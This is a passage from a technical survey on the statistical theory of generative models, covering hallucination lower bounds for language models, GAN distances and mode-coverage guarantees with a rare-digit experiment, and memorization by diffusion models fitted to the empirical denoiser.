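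A model that repeats random training documents makes no false statements. Its distribution is $P_n$, which gives every unseen statement probability zero, although their true total probability is $M_n$. Its miscalibration is therefore at least $M_n$, which makes the bound vacuous.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the others. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of prompts that occur exactly once with an answer, divided by the number $N$ of training samples. If every prompt has at least $E$ wrong answers, then with probability at least 99 percent,

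$$\text{error rate}\ge\mathrm{sr}-\frac2E-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta_c.$$

Here $\delta_c$ compares the total probabilities that the model and the data give to the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/E$. Requiring $\delta_c$ to be small is weaker than requiring full calibration. The theorem also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about $\mathrm{sr}$, so the bound is nearly tight.

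For birthdays, $E=364$. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and $\delta_c=0$, the error rate is at least 18 percent with 100 million samples. With a million samples, this lower bound drops to about 8 percent.

In Kalai and colleagues' theorem, the singleton rate is the fraction of training samples, not of distinct facts, that state a fact found only once in the data. Their summary uses the fraction of facts instead, giving an error rate of at least 20 percent if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once. If a corpus mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each, 20 percent of the facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 20 out of 820 samples, or 2.4 percent.

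### Objections to the assumptions

Calibration is the assumption that a developer can most easily change. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes $\delta_c$ small. If it were not zero, the loss could be lowered by multiplying all the model's probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1. But the loss in this argument is the population risk, and a model that exactly minimizes the empirical risk is $P_n$, which is calibrated to the samples and not to $P$. So the argument applies to models that have not fitted their training text too closely.

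Training after pretraining can also reduce calibration, as it did for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test. Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which are the product of pretraining. A program makes no errors if it looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds none.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that calibrated confidence does not justify generating answers in proportion to that confidence. If a model correctly gives one answer probability 0.6 and four others 0.1 each, sampling from these probabilities is right 40 percent of the time, while always choosing the likeliest answer is right 60 percent of the time. The objection is sound when the model has partial knowledge. For a birthday absent from the training data, all 365 answers are about equally likely, so choosing the likeliest hardly helps, and the model can avoid error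 only by abstaining.

Kalai and Vempala's bound also depends on the assumption of equal probabilities. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but may have different expected probabilities, the bound's error term grows in proportion to $n$. The bound is therefore vacuous once $n$ exceeds roughly the ratio of unseen statements to true ones. They derive bounds that avoid this problem by using a model's innovation rate, the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under their assumptions, giving up calibration reduces false statements only if the model also produces fewer new statements.

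They also note that the framework does not define truth semantically. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training data could produce it. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia does not contain.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that treating all unseen statements alike makes discovery impossible for any learning algorithm. They add a set of plausible candidates, each true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ given the training data. Among the candidates a model generates, the expected ratio of true to false then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is one discovery per false statement when $\alpha=\beta=1/2$.

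Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. They varied the share of facts that occurred only once in the training set. Models trained on a larger share of these facts recovered more results that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs. So in fields where known facts make some unknown ones plausible, the missing mass is not all error. Their objection does not apply to facts like birthdays, because known birthdays do not make unknown ones more plausible.

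Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on simple models that choose each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 samples of film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As the share of samples whose fact occurred only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 percent. Miscalibration, which the bound subtracts from that share, also rose.

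Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned language models on biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them by repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40 percent without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. They take this as evidence against always removing duplicates. Deduplication also invalidates the Good-Turing estimate, because every fact then occurs exactly once, regardless of the true missing mass.

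The singleton rate does not explain all false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, discusses invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent source of errors. The paper suggests that models represent titles poorly, a problem that a database built from the same training data would not have.

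## Adversarial generators and guarantees at every point

A language model computes a probability for every text, so training can use the likelihood of the samples. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces images without computing how probable any of them is. Its training can therefore only compare a collection of real images with a collection of generated ones, using a second network.

The generator is a network that turns random noise, usually a list of independent Gaussian numbers, into an image. The discriminator is a network $D$ that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for real images and low for generated ones. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, set out the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

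$$\min_G\,\max_D\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ln D]+\mathbb{E}_G[\ln(1-D)]\bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over real images and $\mathbb{E}_G$ is the average over generated ones, so $G$ also stands for the distribution of generated images. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise this value and updating the generator to lower it.

If $P$ and $G$ have densities $p$ and $g$, the best possible discriminator is $D(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+g(x))$. With this discriminator, the objective equals $2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,G)-2\ln2$, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

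$$\mathrm{JS}(P,G)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+G).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and $\ln2$, and equals $\ln2$ when the two distributions do not overlap. The Wasserstein GAN of Arjovsky and colleagues drops the logarithms and limits how steeply the discriminator $D$ can change, so that the best discriminator gives the Wasserstein distance instead.

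Both interpretations assume the true $P$ and an ideal discriminator, but real training has only $P_n$ and a network of limited size. Padala and Gujar note that in practice GANs tend to learn only one mode of the data (one cluster of similar images), a failure known as mode collapse.

### What a limited discriminator measures

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, show what happens when an ideal discriminator compares $P$ with its samples. Let $P$ be a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, so that a typical draw has length about 1. If the number of samples grows only polynomially with $d$, then for large $d$, with high probability,

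$$\mathrm{JS}(P,P_n)=\ln2,\qquad W(P,P_n)\ge1.1.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes its maximum for the same reason that the total variation distance is 1. The bound on the Wasserstein distance holds because independent draws are nearly orthogonal and therefore about $\sqrt2$ apart. In 1,000 dimensions, the probability that a new draw lies within 1.2 of any of a million samples is less than 1 in 30,000, so almost all of the mass must move at least 1.2 to reach the samples. A single atom at the origin is closer to $P$ than the empirical distribution is, at a distance of at most 1.

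So a small distance on the samples does not imply a small true distance, or vice versa. If the generator's distribution is $P$, a list of real samples and a list of generated ones are still more than 1.1 apart. If the generator only returns images from the training list, its distribution is at distance 0 from the list but more than 1.1 from $P$. Adding a little Gaussian noise does not help, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two lists of $n$ samples stays above $\ln2-1/n$ if the noise is small enough.

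The distance that training actually uses is different, because it involves only the discriminators that the network can represent. In its simplest form, this neural net distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{NN}}(P,G)=\max_D\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[D(x)]\bigr|,$$

with the maximum over all settings of the discriminator's $p$ parameters. Arora and colleagues prove that the distance between two lists of samples is within $\varepsilon$ of the distance between their sources once each list has about

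$$n\approx\frac{p\log p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor that depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how sharply the network responds to its parameters. The proof covers the parameter space with a fine grid and applies the union bound over the grid points, as for any finite set of candidates. It shows that these discriminators form a Glivenko-Cantelli class. The result holds throughout training, even though the generator keeps changing, because the error on the real images depends only on the discriminator.

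The same theorem applies to $P$ and $P_n$. With that many samples, $d_{\mathrm{NN}}(P,P_n)\le\varepsilon$, so no discriminator with $p$ parameters can distinguish $P$ from a generator that produces only those $n$ images by more than $\varepsilon$. For a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million images, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size. Arora and colleagues report that later experiments by Arora and Zhang confirmed the lack of diversity.

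Even a generator that exactly optimizes the objective on $P$ itself may not produce a distribution close to $P$. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. If a simple kind of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers commonly assume, then for many natural targets there is a small generator network whose output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator of polynomial size and limited slope can detect the difference.

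Larger discriminators can give convergence to $P$ under further assumptions. In *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) let the generator and discriminator grow with the number of samples and assume a smooth density on a bounded convex region. The expected Wasserstein distance from $P$ is then at most of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, up to logarithms. In 10 dimensions, halving this bound takes 4,096 times the data, whereas halving the bound for $P_n$ takes 1,024 times. The bound therefore does not show that the generator improves on storing the training samples. The theorem also requires the density to stay above a fixed positive value throughout the region. This excludes data with empty gaps between clusters, where missing modes are a particular concern.

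Another approach is to combine several generators. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of about $p\log p/\varepsilon^2$ generators can match any data distribution to within $\varepsilon$, as measured by discriminators with $p$ parameters. In the proof, each generator produces outputs concentrated near a single point drawn from $P$, so the mixture is again close to an empirical measure. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five generators raised the Inception Score, a classifier-based measure of image quality, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single network with about as many parameters as the mixture reached 7.34.

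### A lower bound on the generated density

Zhong and colleagues also use a mixture, but they aim to guarantee that no mode is missing. They first observe that a small overall distance does not ensure this. For example, let $P$ consist of a standard Gaussian with weight 0.9 and two side clusters at $-10$ and $10$ with weight 0.05 each. A single standard Gaussian has total variation distance 0.1 from $P$, but only about two in a billion of its draws land in the side clusters, compared with one in ten draws from $P$.

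Maximum likelihood penalizes missing modes heavily, but it can still select a model that misses them. In another of their examples, the side clusters have weight 0.01 each, and the family contains only the standard Gaussian and a model that gives the three clusters weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The KL divergence of $P$ from the standard Gaussian is 1.28 bits, and from the other model 1.40 bits, so maximum likelihood selects the standard Gaussian, which has no side clusters.

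The goal is therefore a condition at every point:

$$g(x)\ge\psi\,p(x)\quad\text{for all }x,$$

where $\psi$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This keeps the total variation distance below $1-\psi$ and the KL divergence of $P$ from $G$ below $\ln(1/\psi)$. With $\psi=1/30$, these limits are only 0.97 and 3.4, but every cluster appears at least a thirtieth as often as it should.

The algorithm has two settings, the number of generators $T$ and a threshold $\delta$. Each point $x$ starts with weight $w_1(x)=p(x)$. In round $t$, the algorithm divides the weights by their total $W_t$ to get a distribution $P_t$ and trains a generator $G_t$ on it. It then doubles the weight of $x$ wherever $g_t(x)<\delta\,p(x)$, so that later training puts more emphasis on points that $G_t$ produces too rarely. The final generator $G^*$ picks one of the $T$ generators uniformly at random and returns a draw from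 it.

Suppose that every $G_t$ is within total variation distance $\gamma$ of $P_t$. Zhong and colleagues prove that, for every set $S$ with $P(S)\ge2^{-\eta T}$,

$$G^*(S)\ \ge\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma+2\delta}{\ln2}-\eta\Bigr)\,\delta\,P(S).$$

The proof bounds the growth of the total weight. Let $A$ be the set of points whose weight doubles in round $t$. Since $g_t<\delta p$ on $A$, the generator gives $A$ a probability of at most $\delta$, so $P_t(A)$ is at most $\delta+\gamma$. The published proof has the slightly looser bound $2\delta+\gamma$, which means the total weight grows by a factor of at most $1+\gamma+2\delta$ per round.

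A point that $k$ generators neglect ends up with weight $2^kp(x)$. The combined weight of the points in $S$ cannot exceed the total, so on average a point in $S$ is neglected in at most a fraction $(\gamma+2\delta)/\ln2+\eta$ of the rounds. In the remaining rounds $g_t(x)\ge\delta\,p(x)$, and averaging over the $T$ generators gives the bound.

For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, Zhong and colleagues recommend $\delta\approx1/4$ and state that $\psi$ is at least 1/30. But their formula for the best threshold, $\delta=((1-\eta)\ln2-\gamma)/4$, gives 0.147, which raises $\psi$ to about 1/16.

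The number of generators, $T$, limits which sets $S$ the theorem covers. With $\eta=0.01$ and 30 generators, the number used in the paper's image experiments, $S$ must have probability at least 0.81. The paper argues that $T$ need only grow like $\log n$, since a set with probability below $1/n^3$ almost certainly contains no samples. But for 60,000 samples and $\eta=0.01$, $T$ would have to be about 4,800. A larger $\eta$ reduces both the number of generators needed and $\psi$.

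### The version that runs on samples

With real data, $p(x)$ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with weight $1/n$ on each sample. It also trains a discriminator $D_t$ to separate draws from the weighted list from draws from $G_t$. For the ideal discriminator, $1/D_t(x)-1$ equals $g_t(x)/p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the density of $P_t$. The algorithm doubles the weight of sample $x_i$ if

$$\Bigl(\frac1{D_t(x_i)}-1\Bigr)\frac{w_t(x_i)}{W_t}<\frac{\delta}{n}.$$

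Zhong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the list A, A, A, A, A, B, B and $\delta=1/4$. If the first generator produces only A, the ideal discriminator gives A the score $(5/7)/(5/7+1)=5/12$ and B the score 1. For each A, the left-hand side is $(12/5-1)\cdot1/7=1/5$, which is more than $\delta/n=1/28$, so its weight stays the same. For each B, the left-hand side is 0, so its weight doubles. The total weights are now 5/7 for A and 4/7 for B, which normalize to 5/9 and 4/9. If the second generator produced only B, the mixture would return each value half the time and satisfy the goal with $\psi=0.7$.

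The substitution is harmless in this example because the distribution is discrete and the generator can give A and B positive probability too.

Even if $P$ has a density, training still targets the list of samples. The proofs assume that every distribution has a density, and Zhong and colleagues write that results for discrete data sets "follow directly." But if the generator has a density, its total variation distance from any distribution over the listed samples is 1. With $\gamma=1$, the theorem's lower bound is negative for every $\delta$, because $1/\ln 2$ is about 1.44, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

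The update also fails if the discriminator is unrestricted. The generator produces any particular sample with probability zero, so the ideal discriminator gives every sample the score 1 and everything else the score 0. The left-hand side of the test is then 0 for every sample, and all the weights double. Dividing by their total restores the original weights of $1/n$, so every round starts from the same distribution and the algorithm reduces to $T$ separate training runs on the same data.

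Pixel values are whole numbers, so both distributions can be treated as discrete, but the theorem then applies only to generators that memorize. The training images have a total probability of 1 under the list, so a generator within $\gamma=0.1$ of it must return exact copies of training images at least 90 percent of the time.

It is better to keep the true $P$ as the target and use the samples only to estimate it. The unknown density then cancels from the update. A sample whose weight has doubled $k$ times has weight $2^k/n$ in the practical version and $2^kp(x)$ in the original one. The test uses only the ratio of this weight to its starting value, $1/n$ or $p(x)$, and that ratio is $2^k$ in both versions. So Zhong and colleagues are right that the update does not need $p(x)$, but the reason is this cancellation, not the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem.

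The discriminator must still estimate the ratio of two densities at each sample. Like density estimation, this requires a restriction on the functions it can learn. A network of limited size and training time tends to give nearby images similar scores, so it in effect compares how common real and generated images are in a neighbourhood. The width of that neighbourhood acts like the bandwidth of a kernel estimate and depends on the architecture and the training.

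Zhong and colleagues do analyse imperfect discriminators. Suppose that, in each round, the points that $G_t$ covers but whose weight doubles anyway have probability at most $\varepsilon'$ under $P_t$. Suppose also that, among the rounds in which a point's weight does not double, the generator really covers it at a lower threshold $\delta'$ in at least a fraction $\lambda$. The guaranteed coverage becomes

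$$\Bigl(1-\frac{\gamma+2\delta+\varepsilon'}{\ln2}-\eta\Bigr)\,\delta'\lambda.$$

When all weights double, $\gamma+2\delta+\varepsilon'$ is at least 1 and this bound is negative too. The conditions are reasonable for a well-regularized discriminator, but checking them requires the true density.

### Sets, and a counting argument

Since a single point has probability zero under a density, Zhong and colleagues state their theorem for sets and recover the condition at every point as $T$ tends to infinity. This last step is sound when $P$ and all the generators have densities, because $g\ge\psi p$ almost everywhere exactly when $G(S)\ge\psi P(S)$ for every set $S$. They add that the theorem covers individual points in a real data set, because each has positive probability. But if $S$ is a single training image, $P_n(S)$ is at least $1/n$, while a generator with a density gives $S$ probability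 0.

They also offer a counting argument to get from the samples to new data. Suppose that some mixture fails to satisfy $g^*(x)\ge\psi p(x)$ on a set of probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance that all $n$ samples miss this set is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If there are $|\mathcal G|$ essentially different generators, there are at most $|\mathcal G|^T$ mixtures, so the probability that any bad mixture passes on every sample is at most

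$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\,|\mathcal G|^T.$$

This is small when $n$ exceeds $T\ln|\mathcal G|/\varepsilon$ by a modest margin. A mixture that covers every sample then covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new data.

The argument needs a very large number of samples if we count every setting of the parameters. The image generator in the paper's experiments has about 3.4 million weights. With 32 bits per weight, 30 generators and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the argument needs about 23 billion images. A guarantee about a mode that makes up 1/600 of the data requires $\varepsilon$ below 1/600, and therefore more than a trillion images. Counting only "essentially different" generators would reduce these numbers.

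The argument holds for the true $p$, but using it requires checking that $g^*(x_i)\ge\psi p(x_i)$ at each sample, and $p(x_i)$ is unknown. Replacing $p(x_i)$ with $1/n$ doesn't work because the factor $1/n$ doesn't cancel. The condition would compare a density with $\psi/n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows, so even a generator that badly neglects a region would eventually satisfy it.

No other algorithm can guarantee a fixed $\psi$ for all densities. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a million groups of 1,024 cells, give each group equal probability, and put all of a group's probability in one randomly chosen cell. A list of 1,000 samples reveals at most 1,000 of the chosen cells. Let $S$ consist of the chosen cells that the samples don't reveal, so that $P(S)\ge0.999$. The samples contain no information about which cells these are, so any generator built from them gives $S$ a probability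 of at most 1/1,024 on average over the random choices. Therefore, $\psi$ is typically no more than about 0.001 for some of these densities, and using more cells per group makes it smaller.

### The experiment with rare digits

Zhong and colleagues tested whether their method finds a rare mode in images. They added 100 handwritten "1"s from MNIST to 60,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, trained several methods on the combined set, and generated 900,000 images with each. A separate classifier counted the "1"s. The comparison included *AdaGAN* (2017), which also adds generators one at a time and lowers the weights of training examples that the current mixture of generators already covers, and DCGAN, a single convolutional GAN with about as many parameters as the 30 generators together.

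The "1"s make up 0.166 percent of the training images, so a generator that reproduced their share would return about 1,500 of them.

| Method | Images classified as "1" | Share of output, percent | Output share relative to training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 13 | 0.0014 | 0.9 percent |
| *AdaGAN* | 60 | 0.0067 | 4 percent |
| Zhong and colleagues | 289 | 0.032 | 19 percent |

A fourth method, MGAN, which trains several generators at once, produced no "1"s. The new method did much better than the others but still produced "1"s only about a fifth as often as they occur in the data. Nobody measured how far each generator was from its weighted target, but if every distance had been within 0.1 in total variation, the theorem with the best threshold would guarantee that a set this rare is generated at least about 2.6 percent as often as it occurs in the training data.

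Some of the hits are classifier errors. On inspection, the hits from DCGAN and *AdaGAN* did not look like "1"s, so a generator can get as many as 60 hits without producing any "1"s. The classifier's average confidence was 0.68 for the new method's hits and below 0.5 for the others, and the hits with the highest confidence did resemble "1"s.

Unrestricted discriminators would have kept all the weights equal, but here the "1"s' share of the total weight rose from 0.17 percent to a peak of about 0.5 percent. This rise was modest, since the share would have passed one half within ten rounds if only the weights of the "1"s had doubled in each round. Either the discriminators rated some "1"s as covered, or the weights of many clothing images doubled as well.

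Zhong and colleagues suspected that a single generator can learn a mode once the mode makes up about 0.5 percent of the data. When they trained one on the clothing images and 300 "1"s, 0.042 percent of its output counted as "1"s, about 8 percent of their share in the data. They suggest measuring how under-represented a mode is by its peak weight. A referee for the conference NeurIPS (2019) objected that computing this weight requires knowing the modes beforehand.

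The advantage was clearer in two dimensions. On a grid of 441 small clusters plus one far away, the new method covered every cluster with 9 generators in 134 minutes. *AdaGAN* had not found the distant cluster after 25 generators and 437 minutes.

### Later work on coverage

A weaker goal is to satisfy the condition for most of the data instead of all of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this for language models. Their coverage profile is the probability of drawing an example to which the model $q$ gives at most $1/N$ of its true probability:

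$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim P}\Bigl[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\ge N\Bigr].$$

A small value is good, and $N$ plays the role of $1/\psi$. The profile matters when a program draws several answers from a model and keeps the best one, because the number of draws needed depends on how much the model underweights good answers. A small KL divergence is enough for good coverage, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)}{\ln(N/e)}\qquad(N>e).$$

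For example, if the divergence is 0.1, then for at least 95 percent of the data, the model's probability is more than a thirtieth of the true probability.

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. If an event of probability 0.001 never appears in the samples and the model gives it probability zero, the coverage profile is only 0.001.

The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that maximum likelihood achieves good coverage in general if the model class contains $P$. For a class with $d$ parameters, the coverage profile is of order $d/n$, up to logarithms, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the texts. Coverage is good because each sample that the model gives less than $1/N$ of its true probability lowers the log likelihood by at least $\ln N$ compared with $P$. Gains on other samples can offset only a limited number of these losses,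 so a model with many of them cannot have the highest likelihood.

The guarantee here comes from the model class and does not require knowing $p(x)$ at the samples. But it gives no way to measure a given model's coverage, because the profile depends on the unknown probabilities, as Chen and colleagues point out.

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that samples are not always enough even to tell which of two models has better coverage. The coverage profile jumps when a ratio of probabilities crosses $N$, so two data distributions too similar to distinguish can give opposite rankings. Samples are enough if every possible value has a minimum probability, which is never true of a density, and no ratio is too close to $N$. With $N=30$, a minimum probability of 0.001 and ratios at least 1 away from 30, their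 bound requires about 33 million samples at 95 percent confidence.

Comparing models is easier when the set of tests is limited. Aiyer and colleagues show that samples are enough to rank models to any accuracy if the tests are a set of yes-or-no functions with finite VC dimension. This is consistent with the result for neural net distance. For total variation, which allows every test, samples are still enough to pick, from two models, one whose distance from $P$ is at most three times the other's, plus a small error.

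Other guarantees assume coverage at the start. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* (2026) proves that no mode disappears as a generator gradually transforms one distribution into another, but it assumes that each mode has at least a fixed probability at both ends. A stronger version bounds the density from below, but it also assumes such a bound at both ends.

Density ratios can also show where a trained generator covers the data poorly. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) estimates a ratio between 0 and 2 that is near 2 where the generator produces too few samples and near 0 where it produces unrealistic ones. Like the weight-doubling test, this estimate needs a restricted model, because an unrestricted fit to real and generated samples with no image in common would assign 2 to every real sample and 0 to every generated one.

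Simpler scores count how many real samples have a generated sample nearby. According to *CADMA* (2026), these scores can be too high because they don't account for how many real samples share the same few generated neighbours. At the rate in the clothing experiment, a generated list as long as the training list would contain about 19 "1"s, compared with 100 real ones, yet a score based only on nearness could count all 100 as covered. *CADMA* instead matches real and generated samples within each neighbourhood and counts the surplus real samples as mode dropping.

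## Diffusion models: when an exact fit returns the training set

A GAN relies on its discriminator to treat nearby images alike. A diffusion model instead smooths the data by adding noise. It generates an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. The noisy samples have a density at every positive noise level, so the mismatch between atoms and densities that undermined Zhong and colleagues' proofs does not arise during training, but it returns at the end of generation, when the noise falls to zero. At that point, a model that fits the training objective exactly produces only training samples.

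### Noise, denoising and the score

Let $x$ be a data point and $z$ a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each coordinate. The noisy version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$ is $y=x+\sigma z$. If $x$ comes from $P$, then $y$ has the blurred distribution $P^\sigma$, with density $p_\sigma$. Many diffusion models also shrink the data as they add noise, which rescales the formulas below without changing the argument.

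A network learns to undo the noise. Its output $D(y)$ is a guess at the clean data point, and the aim is to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\,z}\,\|D(x+\sigma z)-x\|^2.$$

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the optimal denoiser is $D^*(y)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$, the average of the clean data points that could have led to $y$, each weighted by its probability given $y$.

This average also gives the score, the gradient of $\log p_\sigma$. The density $p_\sigma(y)$ is the average over $P$ of $g_\sigma(y-x)$, where $g_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The gradient of $g_\sigma(y-x)$ with respect to $y$ is $g_\sigma(y-x)\,(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Averaging this over $P$ and dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ gives

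$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)=\frac{D^*(y)-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trace this identity to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961) in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). Because of this identity, a network trained only to remove noise also estimates the gradient of the log density.

To generate an image, we start from pure noise at a large $\sigma$ and lower $\sigma$ gradually. Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, use the equation

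$$\frac{dy}{d\sigma}=\frac{y-D(y)}{\sigma}.$$

Each time $\sigma$ falls by 1 percent, $y$ moves 1 percent of the way towards its denoised version. If $D^*$ is the denoiser at every noise level, $y$ has the distribution $P^\sigma$ at each $\sigma$, and therefore the distribution $P$ when $\sigma$ reaches zero.

### The exact minimizer on the samples

Training replaces $P$ by $P_n$, so the objective becomes

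$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_z\|D(x_i+\sigma z)-x_i\|^2=\int\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_\sigma(y-x_i)\,\|D(y)-x_i\|^2\,dy.$$

If there are no restrictions on $D$, we can choose its value at each $y$ separately. At a given $y$, the integrand is a weighted sum of squared distances from $D(y)$ to the samples, and the weighted mean minimizes it:

$$D_n(y)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

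This is the empirical denoiser, the true denoiser for $P_n$, and it depends on $P$ only through the samples. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) derives the corresponding score after stating that the data distribution is approximately the empirical one when there are enough samples. The paper then studies what goes wrong when a model fits the empirical distribution exactly.

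The weights fall faster with distance when $\sigma$ is smaller. Suppose the squared distances from $y$ to its two nearest samples are 1 and 1.1. The ratio of their weights is $e^{0.1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is 1.05 at $\sigma=1$, 148 at $\sigma=0.1$ and about 500 million at $\sigma=0.05$. At low noise the average therefore nearly equals the nearest sample.

Once one sample $x_k$ has nearly all the weight, $D_n(y)$ is approximately $x_k$, and the equation for generation makes $y-x_k$ shrink in proportion to $\sigma$, so $y$ equals $x_k$ at $\sigma=0$. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback, because moving closer to a sample raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it.

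The same conclusion follows without tracking any path. Generating with the true denoiser for a distribution reproduces that distribution. Since $D_n$ is the true denoiser for $P_n$, the generator returns each training sample with probability $1/n$.

### Two samples from a standard normal distribution

Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution on the line, and suppose that the training set consists of the two samples $-1$ and $+1$. The weight of $+1$ at $y$ is $1/(1+e^{-2y/\sigma^2})$, so the empirical denoiser is

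$$D_n(y)=\tanh(y/\sigma^2),\qquad\text{whereas the true denoiser is}\qquad D^*(y)=\frac{y}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The table compares them at $y=0.5$ and gives their mean squared errors. The true denoiser has the same error on these two samples as on new data.

| $\sigma$ | $D_n(0.5)$ | $D^*(0.5)$ | Error of $D_n$ on the samples | Error of $D_n$ on new data | Error of $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
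| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.038 |

At high noise, replacing $P$ with the empirical distribution is tolerable because the noise blurs the individual samples together. At $\sigma=0.2$, the empirical denoiser maps a noisy input of 0.5 to the sample at 1, although a clean value near 0.5 is far more likely under $P$. Its score there is $+12.5$, while the true score is $-0.48$, which points in the opposite direction. The empirical denoiser's error is nearly zero on the samples but more than ten times the true denoiser's error on new data.

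Generated samples differ in the same way. With $D^*$, the equation has the solution $y\propto\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so a path that starts at $y=5$ when $\sigma=10$ ends at 0.50. With $D_n$, every path that starts at a positive $y$, including this one, ends at 1, and every path that starts at a negative $y$ ends at $-1$.

With more samples, the empirical distribution can replace the true one at lower noise levels, but in high dimensions this improvement is slow, as it is for blurred empirical measures in general. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai et al., 2025) uses Weed and Bach's Wasserstein bounds to show that copying the samples differs meaningfully from drawing new ones when the number of samples $n$ grows polynomially with the dimension $d$, but not when $n$ grows like $e^{d\log d}$.

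### Copies in trained models

Trained diffusion models sometimes copy their training data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced training images. But most of their output is new, so their networks cannot have learned the empirical denoiser exactly.

Most of the experiments below count a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This test works best on training sets without duplicates. If an image occurs twice, a generated copy is about equally close to both occurrences, so the test misses it.

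Some researchers attribute trained models' ability to generate new images to the size of the network, others to the length of training, and others to the kinds of function that the architecture favours.

### Limited capacity

The empirical denoiser has to store $n$ samples and switch sharply between them. In the two-sample example, its slope at 0 is $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=0.2$ this is 25, compared with 0.96 for the true denoiser. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that for well-separated samples, the maximum slope of the empirical score grows like $1/\sigma^4$ as the noise falls. A small network may be unable to represent such a function.

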